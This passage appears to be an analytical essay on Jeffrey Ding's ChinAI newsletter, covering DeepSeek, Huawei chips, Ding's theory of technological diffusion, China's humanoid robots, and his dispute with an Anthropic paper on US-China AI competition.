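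SuperCLUE's scores show how far behind Chinese companies were but not why. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money.

The rankings from this period have not held up well. In issue #264 Ding listed Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot and MiniMax as the "first tier" of Chinese developers, leaving out DeepSeek. By the summer of 2026, ChinAI was previewing an article that described the collapse of the 2023 start-up boom. Investors' ranking of two of the survivors has also reversed. Soon after Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, MiniMax was worth nearly twice as much as Zhipu, but about six months later Zhipu was worth around six times as much as MiniMax.

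### DeepSeek, from a link to a feature

DeepSeek first appears in these issues in late 2024, in #291, where its V2.5 model was one of two Chinese open models that beat Meta's best on Chinese prompts. In the same issue, Ding wrote that DeepSeek had "really impressed lately" and recommended a long interview with Liang Wenfeng, which a doctoral student at Northwestern had already translated. He credited Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, for pointing him to it. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, write that China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, so Ding was slightly early by that standard.

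Ding also did not expect DeepSeek's release of R1, a reasoning model that rivaled o1, in January 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that it put Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier", and technology stocks lost more than a trillion dollars in value. "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong," Ding told Fortune (2025), referring to China's ability to produce such breakthroughs. He had himself published evidence that the gap was shrinking, but the last figure he had reported showed it widening again.

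In 2025, ChinAI's readers voted overwhelmingly for an editorial from *Beijing Cultural Review* that contrasted America's "runaway tech capital" with DeepSeek's supposedly human-centred approach. Ding translated it as *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* but found some of its comparisons too crude. He also translated more practical reporting, such as a March article for Leiphone's AI channel in which Bao (2025) described nearly twenty AI chip companies busy with announcements after DeepSeek's success.

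Much of the excitement about DeepSeek in spring 2025 was over how quickly Chinese hospitals, local governments and even the military were installing it. Ding found that they mostly did so by buying "all-in-one machines", servers sold with the model already installed. In *China's AI appliance chaos*, Amanda Liang counted over 100 DeepSeek-branded systems on the market in May 2025, at prices that varied a hundredfold.

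Then customers stopped buying. Zhao (2025) reported for Leiphone in July that the machines were attracting no new big customers and no returning ones, and Ding translated her article for issue #321, ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*. The review in issue #348 gives the reasons:

- Some machines ran only "distilled" versions of DeepSeek, smaller models that imitate the full one.
- Owners often couldn't update the software without buying new hardware.
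- Many sellers wanted a quick sale, and many buyers wanted a press release.
- Companies that tried to use the machines seriously often found that they lacked the staff to maintain them.

This is among ChinAI's best work on large models. While English-language commentators were still treating installation announcements as proof of use, Ding found a reporter who had looked at what happened afterwards. It also suits his argument about China's "diffusion deficit", so it deserves a closer look. Issue #348 can't confirm issue #321, because Leiphone's review summarises Leiphone's own earlier report. Amanda Liang's article independently supports the account of a disorderly market, but it came out before the fall. Customers who give up on a box may also start using DeepSeek over the internet, which box sales don't measure. The translated articles give stronger support to the claim that the machines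 failed than to the verdict on DeepSeek's adoption in the issue's title.

### V4 and the Huawei question

Ding was much quicker to cover DeepSeek's next big model. The company released a preview of V4 on Friday 24 April 2026. The following Monday, Ding sent readers two translated articles about it in issue #356, "DeepSeek as Road Builder", a fitting nickname for a company that publishes its models for others to build on. One article was titled "DeepSeek Overly Understated" and the other was the warning against underestimating the company.

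Muller (2026) reports in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and the cheaper V4-Flash has 284 billion, and that the model can take in about a million words at once. In a standard design the model compares every token with every other, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. Ding's issue included a table of the methods different companies have found to reduce this computation, which matters more to a developer that can't buy the best chips. Fortune (2026) suggested that the export controls may have helped Chinese start-ups by forcing them to learn to work with scarce computing power. That may be true of efficiency, but the same shortage can also lead a developer to abandon a training run, as happened with R2.

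On the day of V4's release, Huawei announced "full support" for DeepSeek's models on its Ascend chips. Three weeks later Ding published issue #359, "DeepSeek's 'Huawei-like' Mission in AI". The comparison is partly apt, since Huawei is the best-known case of a Chinese company rebuilding its supply chain after American sanctions. Huawei's founder has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek also protects its independence. When it raised $7.4 billion in 2026, Liang Wenfeng put in two-fifths of the money himself and outside investors got no voting rights.

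Why DeepSeek turned to Huawei is disputed. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief of the technology publication The Information, broke the story of that funding round. In Analyse Podcast's *How to Actually Read the China's AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang* (2026), she said that people assume the government ordered the switch, but that "it's actually the opposite". She said DeepSeek spent much of 2025 adapting its models to Huawei's chips, and began before Huawei knew about it. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had recommended using Huawei chips in training. Both could be right, since DeepSeek could have started for its own reasons and later received official advice to continue. Because two governments could restrict its supply of Nvidia chips, DeepSeek had a good commercial reason to want a second supplier, whatever officials said.

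Many reports also confused running a model on Huawei chips with training it on them. In July 2026 ChinAI rejected stories that DeepSeek's and Zhipu's latest models had been trained entirely on Chinese chips. It did so in the preview about Meituan, which was the first to train a trillion-parameter model on Chinese hardware alone, using a cluster of 50,000 chips. Five months earlier, issue #348 had described China's new chip companies as aiming to compete with a gaming card.

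## Ding's theory of technological diffusion and his part in the US-China debate

In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries overtake each other economically by using new technology across many industries, and that which country invented it matters much less. He therefore has a reason not to be too impressed when a Chinese company trains a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. Much of his commentary on China in ChinAI, and nearly all of his advice to American policymakers, follows from this argument.

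### The argument of the book

Ding argues against what political scientists call leading-sector theory. It holds that each industrial revolution creates a few fast-growing new industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. The country that innovates first in them earns monopoly profits until others catch up, and turns its head start into power. A government that believes this will try to spot the next such industry and dominate it.

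Ding thinks the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which can raise productivity almost everywhere. This takes decades, because companies have to reorganise their work around the technology and other inventions have to come first. The gains are also spread over the whole economy, so no country can capture them by monopolising one industry. A country pulls ahead by adopting the technology more widely than its rivals do. In the Sinica podcast interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding said leadership depends less on "who can create the most brilliant Silicon Valleys" than on who builds the best channels for diffusion.

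Ding considers broad engineering education the most important of these channels. Adapting a general technology to a particular mill or bank takes large numbers of competent engineers trained in common methods, and a country can lack them even if it has the world's best scientists.

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had better elite technical schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt machinery for different trades. In the second, Germany dominated synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. Ding argues that the United States stayed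 ahead because it computerised more of its economy and trained far more software engineers.

Japan is probably his best case, because leading-sector theory made a clear prediction that failed. But Japan also had a financial crash in the early 1990s and an ageing workforce, so it isn't a clean test. Ding also has some freedom in deciding, in hindsight, which technology was the general-purpose one. For the second industrial revolution he chooses machine tools over the better-known electricity, arguing that electricity spread too late to explain America's rise before 1914. By the same reasoning, AI may be too recent to tell us much about China's position today, which is partly why he relies on figures for older digital technology.

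Ding's fourth example of the danger of counting inventions is the Soviet Union. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he points out that by 1970 the country spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other. American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But one comparison of progress in nine fields ranked the Soviet Union first at pioneering new technology and last at adopting it, and its productivity growth was already slowing.

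### Measuring the deficit

Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that assessments of China make the same mistake. To measure innovation and diffusion separately, he sorted the indicators in the World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Innovation Index into two groups. The quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies count as innovation, while links between businesses and universities count as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group.

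He presented the results and several other indicators to the Senate intelligence committee in September 2023. The figures below come from that testimony (Ding, 2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*.

| Indicator | Data from | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank on innovation indicators | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank on diffusion indicators | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
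| Rank for access to and use of digital technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Companies' cloud computing adoption | 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
| Universities with at least one author of a paper at a leading AI conference | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
| AI papers written jointly by industry and universities | 2015–19 | Less than half the US number | Most in the world |

China ranks almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind it on diffusion. China ranks 33 places lower on diffusion than on innovation, but the United States also ranks 15 places lower, and Ding doesn't say that America has a diffusion deficit. China's drop is therefore only about 18 places larger than its main rival's.

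Some of that may come from the choice of indicators. Measures based on a country's top three universities or companies favour large countries, since a country of 1.4 billion people needs only three good ones. Measures of average access put a large country with many poor rural areas at a disadvantage. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between countries, so 83rd place could be far behind 16th or fairly close to it.

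Ding's university comparison fits his theory awkwardly. He treats a single conference paper as the minimum standard for a university to train an average AI engineer, but publishing research is different from teaching people to apply it. The comparison would leave out a provincial Chinese university that trains thousands of decent programmers but never publishes at these conferences.

A bigger problem is that the data are old. Ding was still using the 2017 ranking, in the present tense, in September 2024. His figures are reasonable evidence that China had a diffusion deficit around 2020, but they are too old to establish whether it has one in 2026.

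Ding has always limited the claim to long-run economic growth. He told the senators that it has less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains or military power, where being first may matter more.

His policy advice follows from the deficit. He told the committee to "keep calm" about China's AI, and rejected the argument that regulating American AI would let China race ahead. He wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it from 1972 to 1995, and to fund community colleges and services that help small businesses adopt AI. A year later he added that Washington should worry less about China overtaking the United States and more about how China might behave as a "peaking power" in a long slowdown.

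### The humanoid robots

Ding argues for his theory most combatively in the robotics issue of August 2026, #372, which he dedicated to the man who always brings up robots at Ding's talks. The translated article, from *LatePost*, describes a robot at a bearing factory that took 70 seconds to move a bearing to a nearby bin. The reporters thought it would be useless there even at ten times the speed. Another robot took 90 seconds to carry a box to a shelf. Investors valued one of the two companies behind the article's demonstrations at about $6 billion and the other, less than a year old, at over $1 billion.

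*LatePost*'s account of who buys the robots is more damaging. A local state-owned company takes a stake in a robot maker, sets up a joint venture with it to collect training data, and then buys its robots for the venture. According to one company's prospectus, four of its five largest customers were local governments or state-linked bodies. Unitree, the best-known Chinese maker of humanoids, earned over 70% of its 2025 revenue from research uses and under 10% from industry. Half of that industrial revenue came from corporate tours, so factory work made up less than 5% of the total. One data centre for robots bought 80 million yuan's worth of robots and later resold some to schools.

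Ding likened these purchases to SpaceX buying Tesla's unsold Cybertrucks. He criticised the American ban on foreign robots as counterproductive because it treats the sector as a threat. He seems to be right on the narrow question of whether humanoids give China an economic advantage now.

But the slow demonstrations are evidence of a failure of invention, which is supposed to be China's stronger side, rather than a diffusion deficit. A robot that takes over a minute to move a bearing is a bad product, and factories in any country would refuse to buy it. The purchases by state-linked companies fit the theory better, because they show how money can make a technology look widely used when it isn't.

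Ordinary industrial robots, such as those that weld car bodies, are a harder case for Ding. He told the Senate that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt them, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. But the International Federation of Robotics estimates that Chinese factories have installed about half of the world's new industrial robots each year since 2021, although China has only around 30% of world manufacturing. This is diffusion into production, so it supports the argument of the man in Ding's audience better than any Unitree product does.

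### Does the theory choose the articles?

The twelve issues from March to early June 2026 suggest that Ding's interest in diffusion only partly explains what the newsletter covers. One has "overhyped embodied AI" in its title, but two are about DeepSeek and the others cover subjects such as safety tests, surveillance in universities and Huawei's software. Most of these look like responses to the news. The essay readers chose in October for issue #377, on American dominance of data centres, has little to do with whether Chinese companies adopt AI.

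The theory influences how Ding interprets articles, and the articles can also serve as evidence for the theory. When he told the Senate that Chinese companies faced an "implementation gap" in making large models cheap enough for small businesses, he cited two issues of ChinAI, one from 2022 and one from 2023. If he picks articles partly because they fit the theory and then cites them in support of it, the evidence will look stronger than it is. The Chinese reporting may still be right, but someone else needs to check it against a proper sample of companies.

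His exceptions also make the theory harder to test. Ding accepts that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very quickly, but says they don't represent the general trend. That's plausible, though a critic could reasonably ask how many exceptions he would allow. Clear evidence against the theory would include surveys showing that small Chinese manufacturers and service companies use cloud computing and AI about as much as American ones, or a sustained rise in China's productivity growth that economists could trace to digital technology.

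### Newer evidence

Ding has a poor record of judging Chinese invention. In 2023 he wrote with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao in *Foreign Affairs* that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months", weeks after his survey with Xiao had found the best Chinese models not far behind. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview from that December, he still called China "very much a fast follower". DeepSeek released R1 the next month. This record is a reason for caution about his confident claims on where China stands, but it doesn't refute his theory, since better Chinese models with no more users would increase the diffusion deficit.

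The Chinese government seems to agree with Ding that diffusion matters. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, with targets of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. But officials and managers may try to meet these targets by buying AI systems without putting them to use, as the rush to buy DeepSeek machines that later sat unused shows.

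The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. That count includes people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe. Ding's theory is about whether businesses such as bearing factories redesign their work around the technology, which a count of individual users doesn't measure.

Foreign use of Chinese models is even less relevant to whether China is good at diffusion, although people often cite it as proof. Parekh (2026), in *China's AI Academics turned Super Entrepreneurs (part 2)*, reports that Alibaba's open Qwen models have passed three billion downloads. One company's servers may download the same model many times, so this figure is not a count of users. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that censorship has not stopped these models from competing abroad. But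 when the American company Perplexity offers its customers Kimi, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, the productivity gain goes mostly to Americans, so in Ding's terms this is American diffusion of a Chinese invention.

A more interesting counterexample is OpenClaw, an open-source agent by an Austrian developer. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026) records its popularity in China in the spring of 2026. A country with a diffusion deficit should be bad at adopting a foreign invention this quickly. Still, a craze among programmers and hobbyists may not last or reach ordinary companies. *Better Models Aren't Enough* (Lucia, 2026) reported from a bank's briefing in September that Chinese AI companies were turning their attention to cost, products and paying users. That fits Ding's view that the hard part comes after the model works.

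### Arguing with Washington

Ding was using ChinAI to dispute American claims about China well before the book came out. In 2021, he used issue #144, *Artificial Challenged Intelligence [人工智障]*, to challenge Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Work had said at an Atlantic Council event that Chinese citizens were optimistic about AI while films and books had made Americans more fearful. He added that he had never been to China and was relying on people who had.

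Ding began with the best evidence for Work's claim, a 2019 poll covering 142 countries in which only 9% of Chinese respondents thought intelligent machines would mostly cause harm over the next twenty years. But 20% of Chinese respondents said they didn't know, far more than in the United States, and the pollsters had left out Xinjiang and Tibet. In another survey, 17% of respondents in China supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30% in America. Ding concluded that he didn't know which public was more optimistic.

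That week he translated a collection of jokes about AI by a blogger with over 30 million followers. In one, a camera for catching jaywalkers identifies a face on a bus advertisement as a suspect. In another, a school's facial recognition system labels a dog a stranger. The jokes can't show how many Chinese people share the mood, but they do show that Work's picture was incomplete.

Issue #360, from May 2026, has an angrier tone and contains no translation. It criticizes *2028* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies lead China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, China is nearly level and spreads cheap AI around the world, while its government uses the technology for repression and cyberattacks.

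Anthropic's case rests mainly on compute. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on the answers of American models, which it calls "distillation attacks". Another estimate in the paper is that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington closed these routes. Anthropic also argues that a clear lead would relieve the pressure to release models before testing them properly. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain commercially from such restrictions, but that doesn't make the estimates wrong.

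In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), Ding compares the company to a church and disputes seven of its assumptions. He first mocks its timing, asking why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI smarter than almost all humans for 2026 or 2027 when the company now says 2028. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the paper says that Anthropic expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with their arriving in 2027.

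Ding's case is stronger when he disputes how fast AI spreads. Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding replies that in his book he found slow diffusion for more than ten general-purpose technologies, and that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through transport, communications and logistics. He also rejects the idea that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good, and says that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, though he gives no year for that figure.

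Anthropic and Ding agree that adoption matters. Anthropic's paper lists adoption among the fronts of the competition and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. They disagree about whether China is good at adopting AI, and the paper's evidence is mostly about government plans. Ding's argument is stronger, although his data are old.

Ding and Anthropic disagree about export controls mainly because they differ on how soon AI will change the balance of power. If it does so by 2028, an elevenfold advantage in compute is worth having even if the controls push China into building its own chip industry by the mid-2030s. If it takes ten years or more, as Ding expects, most of the benefit of the controls may come before AI changes the balance of power, and most of the harm when it does. Ding adds that tighter controls would make cooperation with China on safety harder,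 while Anthropic thinks a large American lead would make it easier.

Ding concedes in the footnotes that there is "some validity" to Anthropic's worry that the Chinese government would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, because Chinese rules may require companies to report such flaws to the state. On distillation, he mostly criticizes Anthropic itself, noting that it had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated books. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer the concern about distillation.

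### When AI does the research

The best objection to issue #360 came from a reader who admired the book but commented that Ding had given only a sentence to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Ding had written slightly more than that. He allowed that this could make AI different from earlier technologies, then described an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and they had to redefine their jobs. Ding asks readers to imagine a whole economy doing the same. But the Friday clean-ups were temporary, so the example also shows a small team adjusting fairly fast.

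In June, Anthropic made a stronger claim, warning that AI self-improvement could arrive within two years and calling on leading labs to slow down or pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The article notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) was dismissive, partly because American unemployment was still only 4.3%. The unemployment rate is some evidence that AI's economic effects are slow, as Ding would expect, but it doesn't measure how much research AI does inside a lab.

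In issue #372, Ding joked that believers in rapid AI self-improvement had been "all in on AI 2027", a well-known scenario, before it became AI 2028, and would soon move on to 2030. The repeated delays are a good reason to distrust the next date, but AI may already be speeding up the labs' work. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that developers were increasingly using AI to help train new models, and it expected frontier models to help build their own successors. The paper doesn't measure how much this speeds up research.

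Faster research wouldn't by itself refute Ding, because his theory is about how countries use technology rather than who invents it. He argues that countries pull ahead when they have enough engineers to adapt a general technology to thousands of particular workplaces. If AI agents could do much of this work, that would weaken his theory, and the gap between 29 universities and 159 would matter a good deal less. A bearing factory could rent AI agents to do the work of engineers it was never able to hire, provided that someone had the chips to run them.
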